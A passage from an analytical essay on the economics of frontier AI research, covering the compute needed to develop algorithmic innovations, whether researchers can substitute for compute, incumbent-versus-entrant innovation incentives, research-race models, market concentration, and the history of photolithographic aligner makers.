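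| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words ahead | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | $530,000 to $800,000 |

The algorithm in the last row took the most compute to develop of the 36. About half could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or on a machine with eight H100s. The transformer, which accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, is among those that needed the least compute. Its benefits grow with scale, but it was already clearly better than its rivals in small runs, so its inventors didn't need a large one to see that it worked.

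Experiments that use little computation can still require a large machine. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without a full training run. Several of these spread a model across many chips, so researchers needed the chips to test them. The two largest used hardware equivalent to roughly 350 and 480 H100s. Universities produced only 7 of the 36, and companies produced the rest.

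Barnett's totals cover only published successes, so they leave out failed experiments, later checks at larger scale, and anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept to itself. The failures could easily use more computing power than the successes. Suppose one idea in 50 works, and a lab must test each with 10^22 operations, at a cost of $20,000. A discovery then costs about $1 million, but only the one successful experiment is published. The study also covers only pretraining, while much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI suggests that training a model the size of GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, although somebody could have had the idea then.

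### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

A lab with little compute might compensate by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists measure how far one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a firm that wants the same research at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula in which σ stays constant:

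F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is experimental compute, L is research labour, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

If γ = 0.5 and compute stays fixed, the effect of giving a lab 100 times as many researchers depends on σ. Research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2 and 10-fold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and no number of extra researchers could more than double it. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The limit can still be high when inputs are complements. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with σ at about 0.83, unlimited research labour would speed up progress around 30-fold.

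Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the firms used much more of it per employee. When Whitfill and Wu treated raw compute as the input to research, they got a σ of 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

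They then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of a frontier model, so they measured the input as research compute divided by the compute in the firm's training runs. If the price of an operation halves while frontier runs grow fourfold, an experiment of a given relative size costs twice as much. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet the firms devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as one would expect if researchers can't do without the experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

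So the two answers differ mainly over whether a small experiment can stand in for a large one, which the data can't settle. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute the firms used for research, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every firm in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's split for the same company and year implies that other R&D cost more than nine times as much as the final runs. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the frontier-experiments estimate could be badly wrong if it changed. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression behind that estimate, so the close fit isn't very informative. The substitutes result is fragile too, because a different way of calculating compute prices lowered the estimate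 from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements.

Other evidence is suggestive at best. In a LessWrong discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one commenter noted that the compute available for AI experiments had changed by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by only three or four. If research needed the two in fixed proportions, one of them should have been nearly useless for much of that time. This is a good argument against a fixed ratio of labour to raw compute, but it is weaker if experiments had to grow along with frontier models. *TasteVal* (2026) found that an AI researcher given more time to think got more from each unit of experimental compute, though the 1.38-times gain measured at the highest setting was within the margin of error. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*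 (2026) still lists experimental compute among the possible bottlenecks.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. This would directly test how much discovery depends on compute, although checking whether the discoveries hold at frontier size would take a frontier budget. For now, they guess that compute accounts for 59 to 75% of research spending at leading labs. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, is 1 and compute's weight is two-thirds, ten times as many researchers would roughly double a lab's research effort, while ten times as much compute would raise it between four and five times. On those numbers, more talent would help a small lab, but the lab would struggle to make up for a lack of compute that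 way.

### How small could the discoverer be?

A university group with eight modern chips could develop an idea whose advantage shows up immediately, as the transformer's did. Ideas whose advantage appears only at 10^22 or 10^23 operations need something more like a well-funded start-up. Renting 500 H100s for a year costs about $9 million to $13 million. At 40% utilisation, they could run some 600 tests of 10^22 operations, or 16 projects the size of the largest on Barnett's list, and perhaps half as many if the chips often sat idle. MiniMax spent more than ten times that rental cost on R&D compute, and OpenAI spent several hundred times as much. The larger firms can try more ideas, including ones that show no benefit below 10^24 or 10^25 operations, which a 500-chip lab would almost certainly miss.

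The compute used to develop a published innovation has been rising about 2.5-fold a year. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain just part of the increase. Some of the rest probably reflects researchers using whatever compute they had, and Barnett expects that they would run smaller experiments and stop weak ones earlier if compute were short. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 operations, and the lab with 500 H100s could make six attempts a year.

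## Who has more reason to pay for a breakthrough, the leader or a newcomer?

A firm that can afford the experiments may still decide that a discovery isn't worth paying for. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of economic research on competition and innovation, defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between a firm's profit if it invests in research and its profit if it doesn't. By that measure, the same invention can be worth quite different amounts to an incumbent, which already earns money from a frontier model, and to an entrant, which doesn't have one yet.

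A hypothetical market shows why. Customers buy Q units a year at a price of P = 100 − Q, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist makes its largest profit, 400 a year, by selling 20 units at 80 each. Someone then finds a way to make each unit for 40. In AI, a unit might be a batch of answers of a given quality, and the invention might be an algorithm that produces them with less compute.

### The profits an invention replaces

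Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compares a monopolist safe from all rivals with an outside inventor who licenses the invention to a competitive industry. In that setting, the monopolist would use the new method to sell 30 units at 70 and earn 900. But it would no longer earn the old 400, so the invention adds only 500. In the competitive industry, firms sell 40 units at their cost of 60. The inventor can charge them a royalty of 20 a unit, which brings their cost with the new method back up to 60, and collect 800.

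Economists call this the replacement effect. The monopolist has less reason to innovate because the new product replaces profits it already earns, while the outsider has none to lose. Arrow proved that the outsider's incentive is greater for any cost reduction. Tiny improvements are worth almost twice as much to the outsider here, because the competitive industry sells 40 units and the monopolist only 20. That ratio shrinks for larger improvements, but the absolute difference grows, up to the full 400.

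The gap reaches 400 when the innovation is drastic, meaning so much better that its owner can charge the full monopoly price without being undercut by firms using the old technology. In this market, that requires a unit cost below 20. At a cost of 10, for example, the monopoly price is 55, which a firm with costs of 60 can't match. The invention is then worth 2,025 to the outsider and 1,625 to the monopolist.

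Arrow used "monopoly" to mean that barriers kept everyone else out and that only the monopolist could invent. He thought a temporary monopoly, which newcomers could end with their own innovations, was closer to competition. Frontier AI is much more like a temporary monopoly, so it matters what happens when the leader and a newcomer can both pursue the same discovery.

### Paying to keep a rival out

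Richard Gilbert and David Newbery studied that case in 1982. In their model, as Gilbert later summarised it, the firm that spends the most on research is certain to win the patent, so the contest works like an auction. Suppose the entrant wins the method that costs 40 and the incumbent keeps using the old one. If each firm chooses how much to sell given what the other sells (Cournot competition), the price settles at about 67, the entrant earns 711 and the incumbent earns 44.

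The entrant would therefore bid up to 711. The incumbent would earn 900 if it won and 44 if it lost, so it would bid up to 856. This advantage, called the efficiency effect, arises because a monopoly earns more (900) than the two competing firms earn together (756). The old profit of 400 doesn't affect the incumbent's bid, since the incumbent will stop earning it whoever wins. An incumbent that wins the auction by paying 711 has 189 left, less than half of what it earned before the threat appeared.

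The table applies both comparisons to improvements of different sizes. All the amounts are per year.

| New unit cost | Gain to a secure monopolist | Royalties to an outside inventor in a competitive industry | Incumbent's highest bid | Entrant's highest bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (no improvement) | 0 | 0 | 222 | 178 |
| 50 | 225 | 400 | 525 | 400 |
| 40 | 500 | 800 | 856 | 711 |
| 10 (drastic) | 1,625 | 2,025 | 2,025 | 2,025 |

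The top row shows a method that is no better than the old one but would let an entrant into the market. The incumbent would outbid the entrant for it and then have no reason to use it. The two would bid the same amount for a drastic innovation, because whoever wins has the market to itself.

Gilbert lists several assumptions that the incumbent's advantage depends on. Spending more must make winning nearly certain, the patent must block every other way into the market, and the incumbent must have no existing rivals. The entrant must also be unable to win the patent and sell it to the incumbent. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if firms can sell the patents they win, the firm that is better at research always wins the race.

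In the example, if the entrant wins the patent, the two firms together earn 144 more when the entrant sells it to the incumbent than when they compete. If they split that gain equally, the incumbent pays 783. Winning the patent is then worth 783 to either firm, because the entrant would receive that price and the incumbent would avoid paying it. Any other agreed price would also make winning worth the same to both, so the firm with lower research costs can afford to outspend the other. If competition authorities allow the sale, the incumbent still ends up with the market to itself, but the entrant may make the discovery and collect most of its value.

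### When discovery is uncertain

Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 model drops the assumption that the biggest spender always wins. Instead, a firm's research spending determines its arrival rate, the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery. An arrival rate of 0.5 a year means an average wait of two years if nobody else is trying. If the incumbent's rate is h_I and the entrant's is h_E, the discovery comes at a combined rate of h_I + h_E, and each firm's chance of being first is its share of that total.

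To find out how much each will spend, one can value a firm's place in the race as if it were an asset, as *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2012) does. The yearly return on the asset has to equal the firm's current income plus its expected gains and losses. For a drastic innovation worth W to the winner and nothing to the loser, this gives:

r × V_I = 400 − c(h_I) + h_I × (W − V_I) − h_E × V_I

r × V_E = −c(h_E) + h_E × (W − V_E) − h_I × V_E

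Here r is the interest rate, V_I and V_E are the values of the two firms' places in the race, and c(h) is what it costs per year to sustain an arrival rate of h. The equations differ only in the incumbent's 400. Each firm raises its arrival rate until the cost of raising it a little further equals what it would gain from success:

c′(h_I) = W − V_I

c′(h_E) = W − V_E

The incumbent earns 400 a year until either firm succeeds, so its position before the discovery is worth more than the newcomer's. It therefore gains less from success, because its own discovery would end those profits sooner. If both firms face the same research costs, the incumbent chooses the lower arrival rate. This is the replacement effect again. In the auction, both firms would bid the same amount for a drastic innovation, but here the replacement effect gives the newcomer more incentive to pursue it.

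How much the incumbent holds back depends on how soon the discovery is likely to come. The next table uses an interest rate of 10% and research costs that rise with the square of the arrival rate. It assumes the winner keeps its new profits permanently.

| Cost of research | Drastic innovation (unit cost 10): average wait | Entrant's arrival rate ÷ incumbent's | Smaller innovation (unit cost 40): average wait | Entrant's arrival rate ÷ incumbent's |
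|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 29 years | 1.18 | 83 years | 1.35 |
| 20 times lower | 1.7 years | 1.04 | 4.5 years | 1.03 |
| 200 times lower | 2 months | 1.00 | 6 months | 0.91 |

If discovery is remote, the incumbent expects to keep earning its 400 for a long time, so the replacement effect is strong. As discovery gets close, those profits will soon end whatever the incumbent does, so its incentive to invest depends mostly on how much more it earns by winning than by losing. That difference is the same for both firms if the innovation is drastic, but larger for the incumbent if it is the smaller one, for the same reason as in the auction. Gilbert reports that an incumbent can invest at more than twice the entrant's rate if the old technology is a close enough substitute for the new.

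These differences are modest enough that a small gap in research costs can cancel them. In the slowest race for the drastic innovation, the incumbent would match the entrant's arrival rate if its research cost 17% less. If having more compute for experiments makes a discovery a fifth cheaper for leading AI firms than for a newcomer, that cost advantage outweighs the replacement effect in this example.

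In 1985 Reinganum extended the model to many challengers and a series of drastic innovations, each more valuable than the last. The leader still invests less than each challenger. With several challengers, the leader is therefore unlikely to make the next discovery, and the lead should change hands often.

### Do more rivals make each firm spend more?

Two very similar mathematical models give opposite answers about how competition affects research spending. Both consider identical firms racing for a fixed prize, where a firm's chance of succeeding at any moment depends on how much it spends. Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, found that each firm spends less on research as the number of rivals grows, while Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, found that each firm spends more.

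They differ in when the firms pay. Loury's firms pay for all of their research at the start, while Lee and Wilde's pay a small entry cost and then a yearly amount that stops once somebody succeeds. Reinganum (1989), in *The timing of innovation*, a survey of the field, describes the change in the same way. If the prize is worth W, the firm spends x to get an arrival rate of h, and its rivals' rates add up to a, the expected profits are:

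Paying at the start: W × h / (a + r + h) − x

Paying as the race goes on: (W × h − x) / (a + r + h) − F

F is the entry cost. In the first formula, more rivals reduce the firm's expected prize without reducing its costs, so it spends less. In the second, rivals who end the race sooner also reduce the firm's costs. They make staying in the race less valuable too, so the firm has less to lose by ending it quickly. The entrant in Reinganum's model invests more than the incumbent for the same reason.

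If the prize is the drastic innovation and research costs are at the middle level in the table above, two firms that pay at the start spend about 2,480 each, and five spend 1,530 each. If they pay as they go, two firms spend 2,170 a year each, and five spend 3,290. In either case, the first discovery comes sooner with five firms. When firms pay at the start, the average wait falls from 1.6 years with two firms to 0.8 with five, even though each firm spends less, because more firms are trying.

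AI research has both upfront and recurring costs. Anthropic's long-term commitments to buy and lease computing power are closer to upfront costs, since it will owe most of the money even if a rival reaches the next breakthrough first. But a firm that loses one race can still use the chips to serve customers or pursue another line of research, so it doesn't lose all that money. Researchers' salaries and chips rented by the hour are closer to a yearly bill that a firm can stop paying. We therefore can't tell from the theory whether another AI competitor would make OpenAI or Anthropic spend more.

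Both models also assume a fixed prize, though in practice extra competitors usually make it smaller. In the running example, the owner of the method that costs 40 earns 711 a year against one rival with the old method, 625 against two and 576 against three. *Incentives to Innovate in a Cournot Oligopoly* (Delbono and Denicolò, 1988) lets the prize depend on the number of firms in this way, and finds that more rivalry can either raise or lower each firm's spending.

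### How well do these models fit frontier AI?

Predictable scaling only partly resembles the auction. The best model tended to go to whoever was willing to pay most, and incumbents had the most to lose, so the efficiency effect suggests they should have been hard to displace. But in Gilbert and Newbery's model, the incumbent is willing to overpay because winning the patent shuts everyone else out. Outspending rivals on compute in 2024 gave a firm no such protection, because another firm could buy the same chips and train a similar model, as xAI did.

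A search for a radically new method looks more like Reinganum's race, because no amount of money guarantees success and an old product may be worth little afterward. But her clearest result holds only if the innovation is drastic, which in the example means that the unit cost falls by more than two-thirds while every rival is stuck with the old method. So far, new frontier models haven't pushed older technology out of the market. Chinese open-weight models still account for much of OpenRouter's traffic, although they trail the leaders. A breakthrough would have to be much larger than the recent ones to leave such models with no customers.

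Frontier AI also has several incumbents, so each has less profit to lose. If three firms share the example market at a cost of 60, each earns 100 a year. The drastic innovation would add 1,925 a year to the profit of one of these firms and 2,025 to a newcomer's. That gap is 5%, compared with 20% for the single monopolist.

The efficiency effect is also weaker when there are several incumbents, because all of them benefit when one pays to keep a newcomer out. According to Gilbert, John Vickers showed in 1985 that with many incumbents, a newcomer will outbid them for a small enough improvement. With three incumbents and a method that cuts the cost from 60 to 58, an incumbent would pay up to 74 to keep the method from a newcomer, who would pay up to 92 for it. For a larger cut, to 40, the incumbent would again outbid the newcomer, by 609 to 576.

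The three leading AI firms also differ in strength. Gilbert cites work by Jan Boone showing that the most efficient firm values a further improvement most when firms compete aggressively, while the least efficient firm does when competition is weak. Firms tend to compete aggressively when their products are similar, and the leading AI models are close in quality. If Boone's result applies to AI, the firm already ahead has the most reason to pay for a breakthrough.

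Fast turnover weakens the replacement effect only if the breakthrough is likely to last longer than the product it replaces. Models now hold the technical lead so briefly that a leader seems to have little to protect by holding back a better product, but the better product would have a short life too. Suppose each product keeps its profits for half a year on average. At 10% interest, the monopolist's old profits are then worth 190 and the drastic innovation's profits 964. If both lasted forever, they would be worth 4,000 and 20,250. The old profits are about a fifth of the new ones in both cases, so the replacement effect is just as strong relative to the prize. Revenue also seems to outlast a technical lead in AI, since OpenAI and Anthropic both kept growing while the record passed back and forth.

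AI firms generally keep selling older or smaller models alongside their best one, which further weakens the replacement effect. Arrow analysed cheaper ways of making the same product. When the innovation is a new product, a monopolist can sell it to customers who will pay more and sell the old one to everybody else, while a newcomer has only the new one to sell. Gilbert points to an economic model by Shane Greenstein and Garey Ramey in which this makes the new product worth more to the monopolist than to a newcomer.

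The lack of strong patents probably hurts newcomers most. Arrow's outsider gets 800 only by collecting a royalty on every unit the industry sells. If competitors can copy the method without paying, the outsider may collect much less, while a secure monopolist still gains its 500. If the outsider captures less than 62.5% of that 800, it gains less than the monopolist. For example, an inventor that supplies a tenth of the competitive market and can neither license the method nor expand quickly saves 20 on each of its 4 units, so it earns 80.

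Gilbert concludes that without exclusive rights, large firms can have a stronger incentive to find cheaper methods because they apply them to more output. An algorithm that cut compute costs by a tenth would have saved Anthropic nearly $1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up with a $10 million compute bill would have saved $1 million, though it would have gained more if the algorithm had also won it a lot of customers.

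Reinganum's model of a patent race also leaves out experience. A firm's chance of success depends only on its current spending, so a laboratory with ten years of failed experiments is no closer to the discovery than one that has just opened. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* objects that such a contest is hardly a race, because no firm can pull ahead. If past research counts, as it does in models with several stages, an incumbent may be well ahead before a newcomer starts.

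## Does a lead in research grow or shrink?

Two firms with the same arrival rate are equally likely to have the next success. If one unpredictable breakthrough decides the race, past work gives no advantage and each firm wins half the time. If the discovery takes several steps, and the leader needs one more success while the follower needs two, the follower wins only if it has the next two successes. This happens with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the leader wins with probability 3/4. If the follower needs three, the leader wins with probability 7/8.

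The same one-step lead helps much less early in a long race. A leader with nine steps to go, against a follower with ten, wins only 59% of the time. These figures assume that both firms try equally hard regardless of who is ahead, but a firm that falls behind may cut its research, and one that is ahead may relax.

### How hard each firm tries

In *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers (1985) solved a three-step race in which each firm keeps adjusting its effort. The prize is worth 1, and an arrival rate of x costs x²/2 per unit of time. The table shows the efforts Vickers calculated and the chances of winning they imply.

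| Steps left (leader, follower) | Leader's arrival rate | Follower's arrival rate | Leader wins | Leader wins if efforts are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (level) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% | 50% |
| 2, 2 (level) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 50% | 50% |
| 2, 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 77% | 69% |
| 1, 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% | 75% |
| 1, 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% | 88% |

The leader tries harder than the follower in every uneven row, so a lead is worth more than in the simple calculation. The leader tries harder because it gains more from its next success. When the leader has one step left and the follower has two, the leader's position is worth 0.62 and the follower's 0.08. A success gives the leader the whole prize, which is worth 1, so it gains 0.38. A success for the follower levels the race, and a level position is worth only 0.33 because both firms then spend heavily, so the follower gains 0.25.

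Both firms slow their research as the gap widens. Their combined arrival rate is 1.33 when each has one step left, 0.63 when the follower needs two and 0.24 when it needs three. Part of that drop comes from assuming that firms don't mind waiting for the prize, so a leader with no rival would do almost no research. An AI firm that loses sales every month it waits would slow down much less.

Other models show the same general pattern. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), Grossman and Shapiro found that the leader in a two-stage race works harder than the follower, and that both firms speed up if the follower catches up. Harris and Vickers got similar results in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), but when they tracked each firm's progress separately, the results held only under certain conditions.

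### When the follower gives up

The follower never quits in Vickers's race, because a little research is always cheap. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole, examines costlier races. In its first model, research costs each firm a fixed amount per year, and a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with its experience. The prize is large enough to pay for one firm's research, but if both carry on until the discovery, both expect a loss. If one firm starts a day earlier, the other quits immediately.

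The follower quits at the start even though it might have had an almost even chance of winning. Research loses money at first and becomes worthwhile as experience builds up. The leader is always first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival, and after that it never quits. The follower foresees that it will eventually have to quit, so it does so at the start to save money. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that when luck plays no part in the race, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

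A follower has a reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog the leader to become the favourite, which is possible when research happens in separate stages. A firm with less experience might complete the first stage by luck, start on the second while its rival is still stuck on the first, and drive the rival out.

Leapfrogging can also happen when firms learn of each other's progress late. In another of the four economists' models, a firm can advance one step per period, or two steps at more than twice the cost, and it sees its rival's choice only afterward. Suppose the prize is 100, a slow period costs 4 and a fast one costs 10. If the leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two, the follower can tie by going fast while the leader goes slow. The leader guards against this by going fast 80% of the time, and the follower quits 88% of the time. A follower two or more steps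 behind the leader always quits. When firms see each other's progress sooner, a smaller deficit is enough to make the follower quit.

A follower that is not too far behind can also stay in the contest by making risky moves that might let it catch up, according to *Hail Mary Pass* (2023). If those moves stop being risky, the slightest lead is again enough to end the competition. For a small firm such as Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, an unusual research direction is a sensible gamble even if the usual one would make steadier progress.

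The result about tiny leads probably hasn't applied to frontier AI so far. It requires a prize too small to support two racers, but the market has grown fast enough for several firms to keep going. Frontier firms also know much less about one another's ongoing experiments than about one another's products, so a follower has some chance to catch up before the leader reacts. If revenue growth slowed while research costs kept rising, firms a year behind might start to quit even though their scientists still had a fair chance of making the next discovery.

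### What happens in the next race

A firm that wins one race usually starts the next with a better product. Whether it wins again depends partly on how the firms compete for customers. In the previous section's example market, suppose the leader makes each unit for 58, the follower makes each for 60, and the firm that pays more gets a new method that makes each for 56.

If the firms choose quantities, as in the earlier examples, the follower would pay up to 91 for the method and the leader only 78. If they instead undercut each other on price, the less efficient firm sells nothing. The leader would then earn 160 by winning, from a margin of 4 on 40 units, while the follower would earn 84, from a margin of 2 on 42 units. The leader would therefore outbid the follower and increase its lead.

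Vickers found the same contrast over a series of innovations. Fierce price competition makes one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition can let the trailing firm win the next race if each innovation is fairly modest. So a price war between AI firms could make the lead more permanent, even though it looks good for customers. The technical lead has changed hands often so far, but the leading firms' models aren't identical, and not all customers switch to the cheapest.

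Copying can stop a lead from growing, whatever the leader does. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) assumes that when a leader innovates again, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology, so the gap never exceeds one step. The leader therefore gains nothing from further research and does none, which is the opposite of what happens in Vickers's race.

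In their model, two firms are either level or one step apart. Each level firm chooses an arrival rate n₀, and a follower chooses n₋₁:

n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀

π is the leader's profit, and h is the rate at which a follower catches up by copying, without doing any research of its own. Δ measures competition between level firms, from 0.5 if they collude fully to 1 if they compete away all their profits.

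When π = 0.5 and h = 0.3, going from full collusion to full competition raises each level firm's arrival rate from 0.47 to 0.74, because getting ahead becomes the only way to earn a profit. The follower's rate falls from 0.38 to 0.24, because firms that are level now earn little, so there is less to gain from catching up. Firms are level 27% of the time instead of 42%. As competition increases, total innovation rises from 0.785 to 0.804, then falls to 0.790. This is the "inverted U" the paper is known for, though it is very shallow here.

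Aghion and colleagues looked for the hump in real industries by matching patents to 311 firms on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They gave more weight to patents that later patents cited, and took low average profit margins as a sign of strong competition. Their fitted curve peaks at a margin of about 5%, and implies that an industry with a 10% margin produces about 36% fewer citation-weighted patents than one at the peak.

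Innovation can change how competitive an industry is, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes in competition caused by privatisations, the European single market and British monopoly investigations, and the hump-shaped curve hardly changed. They also found that productivity gaps between firms were larger in more competitive industries, as the model predicts. But when they measured innovation by R&D spending instead of patents, on a much smaller sample, the hump was not statistically significant. Later work on American firms found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation, and a reanalysis of the British data found that the relationship was unstable over time.

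The separate effects of competition on level firms and on followers are more useful here than the curve, which I would not use to predict whether another competitor would raise or lower AI research overall. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are close enough that fiercer competition could push each of them to do more research, but it could also lead a firm a year behind to decide that catching up isn't worth the cost.

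### Why a larger market may not have more firms

All these races start with a given number of firms. The economist John Sutton studied how many firms a market can support in the first place, and Sutton (2007), in *Market Structure*, surveys the research that followed. Suppose every firm pays the same fixed cost to enter and they then compete by choosing quantities. Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, gives the number that can break even:

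N = √(S / ε)

S is what customers spend and ε is the entry cost. If entry costs $1 billion, there is room for ten firms when customers spend $100 billion and twenty when they spend $400 billion.

The result changes if firms can improve quality by spending more on research. In a larger market, a better product earns more, so each firm raises its research budget. This extra spending uses up the revenue that would otherwise have supported new firms. Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost. It is sunk because a firm can't recover the money if it leaves the market, and endogenous because competition determines how much each firm spends.

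Senyuta and Žigić (2012), in *Managing Spillovers*, work out a version in which some of each firm's research benefits its rivals. Quality u costs u^β on top of the entry cost, so a higher β means that research buys less quality. A fraction λ of each firm's improvement leaks to every other firm. As the market becomes extremely large, the number of firms that can break even approaches the N that solves:

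βN(1 + (N − 1)λ) = 2(N − 1)²(1 − λ)

With β = 2, this gives the following limits.

| Share of each improvement that leaks | Most firms that can break even, however large the market |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 |
| 25% | 4.1 |
| 40% | 8.7 |
| 45% | 16 |
| 50% or more | no limit |

Without leaks, the $100 billion market would have room for two firms instead of ten, and it would not have room for a third however much it grew. This limit on the number of firms disappears once the leak reaches 2/(2 + β), which is one half here.

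More leakage lets more firms survive, partly because each has less reason to spend on quality. With four firms, a 25% leak reduces each firm's spending on quality by 57%. In Senyuta and Žigić's model, firms can also pay to protect their research. Large leaks may lead them to do so, which again limits how many firms can survive.

Frontier AI has looked much like Sutton's market. As revenue rose sharply, so did spending on compute, and the same three firms kept setting the capability records. The number of developers grew only behind those leaders, where firms often benefit from methods that others paid to discover.

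### One research path or several

Research can be expensive and effective without concentrating an industry. Sutton's condition for concentration depends on how much a firm can win by greatly outspending its rivals, which he measures with an escalation parameter, α. Vahaly, reviewing Sutton's 1998 book, describes α as comparing a new entrant's profitability with existing firms' research spending.

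A simplified calculation shows how α limits the number of firms. Suppose a firm that spends three times as much on research as any rival can earn 30% of the industry's total revenue, S, before paying for that research. Then α is 0.3 / 3 = 0.1. If the industry has N equal firms, each has revenue of S/N and can't spend more than that on research for long. Spending three times as much as they do costs at most 3S/N and earns 0.3S, which is profitable whenever there are more than ten firms. An industry with more than ten equal firms would therefore not stay evenly divided.

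If the industry instead has four research paths, each with a quarter of the customers, and a breakthrough on one path wins no customers from the others, the same calculation allows ten firms on each path, or forty in all. Those firms may still spend as large a share of their revenue on research as before.

Sheldon explains that whether different algorithms create separate paths of this kind depends on how far the products replace each other and whether research on one path helps with another. If one firm improves transformers and another invents a different design, but both sell a general assistant that writes and programs, the better assistant can take the other's customers. The second design gives a newcomer another way to win without making room for two permanent winners. A design that is better only for controlling robots could support a separate group of firms, at least until a general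 model did that job as well.

Evidence from other industries mostly supports the theory. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found that minimum concentration was higher, and fell more slowly as markets grew, in industries where firms compete through spending on research or advertising. Marín and Siotis (2007), in *Innovation and Market Structure*, found strong support in the chemical industry, where high research spending went with higher minimum concentration, particularly when a few product types dominated a market. But α is hard to observe, so researchers have to infer it from research spending and the spread of products. Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations*, another review of the 1998 book, points to problems in fitting Sutton's neat theory to messy evidence.

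### What would make an algorithmic lead last

An algorithmic lead should grow when each discovery depends on earlier work that rivals can't easily repeat. Knowing how to keep a huge training run stable, or which ideas failed at large scale, could let a firm make several further advances before rivals catch up. That knowledge would have been little help in finding the transformer, because small experiments were enough to show that it worked.

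Suppose the leader needs one more success on the established path and the follower needs two, but there is a 50% chance that the winning idea will come from a new path where neither firm has an advantage. If both firms put in equal effort, the new path lowers the leader's chance of winning from 75% to 62.5%. How long the race stays this close depends on whether the first success on the new path makes the next one easier. If it does, a newcomer that succeeds first becomes the leader and can build up the same kind of advantage.

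Followers also reduce the leader's odds by learning from others' work. Suppose the follower can also gain its missing step from published papers and rivals' products, at twice the rate of its own research. The leader's chance again falls from 75% to 62.5%. Even instant copying couldn't push it below 50%, because the follower would still have to make the final discovery itself.

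## What happened in other industries where research decides who leads?

The leading makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, spent heavily on each new generation and still lost the lead. The models of research races, by contrast, assume that a firm improves its chances by spending more. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, gathered research costs and sales for every aligner project between 1962 and 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people in and around the industry. They found that a newcomer took the lead each of the four times the technology moved to a new generation.

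| Generation of aligner | Leader's share of sales | Share won by the previous generation's leader |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none recorded |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The shares cover each generation's sales up to 1986, when the second stepper was still new, so Nikon's share could have changed a lot later.

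All five generations used visible light to transfer a pattern from a mask to the wafer, and much of what engineers had learned from one generation still applied to the next. The difference lay in how the parts had to work together. Henderson and Clark call this architectural innovation, a change in the links between a product's components that leaves the main idea behind each component alone. (AI researchers use "architecture" more narrowly, for the design of a neural network.)

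Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. These machines press the mask against the wafer, which can damage the mask and contaminate the wafer. A proximity aligner holds the mask slightly above the wafer, and the gap must be exact and even. Kasper saw this as a small extension of its existing product, so it slightly modified a mechanism that already separated the mask and wafer before printing and sold the result as a contact aligner with a proximity setting. Customers rarely used the setting. When they complained about its accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in their own processing, which it believed had caused most problems with the older machines. Its engineers examined Canon's proximity aligner and called it "merely a copy" of theirs, because they didn't consider the redesigned gap mechanism important. Kasper left the industry in 1981. GCA later dismissed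 Nikon's stepper as a copy too.

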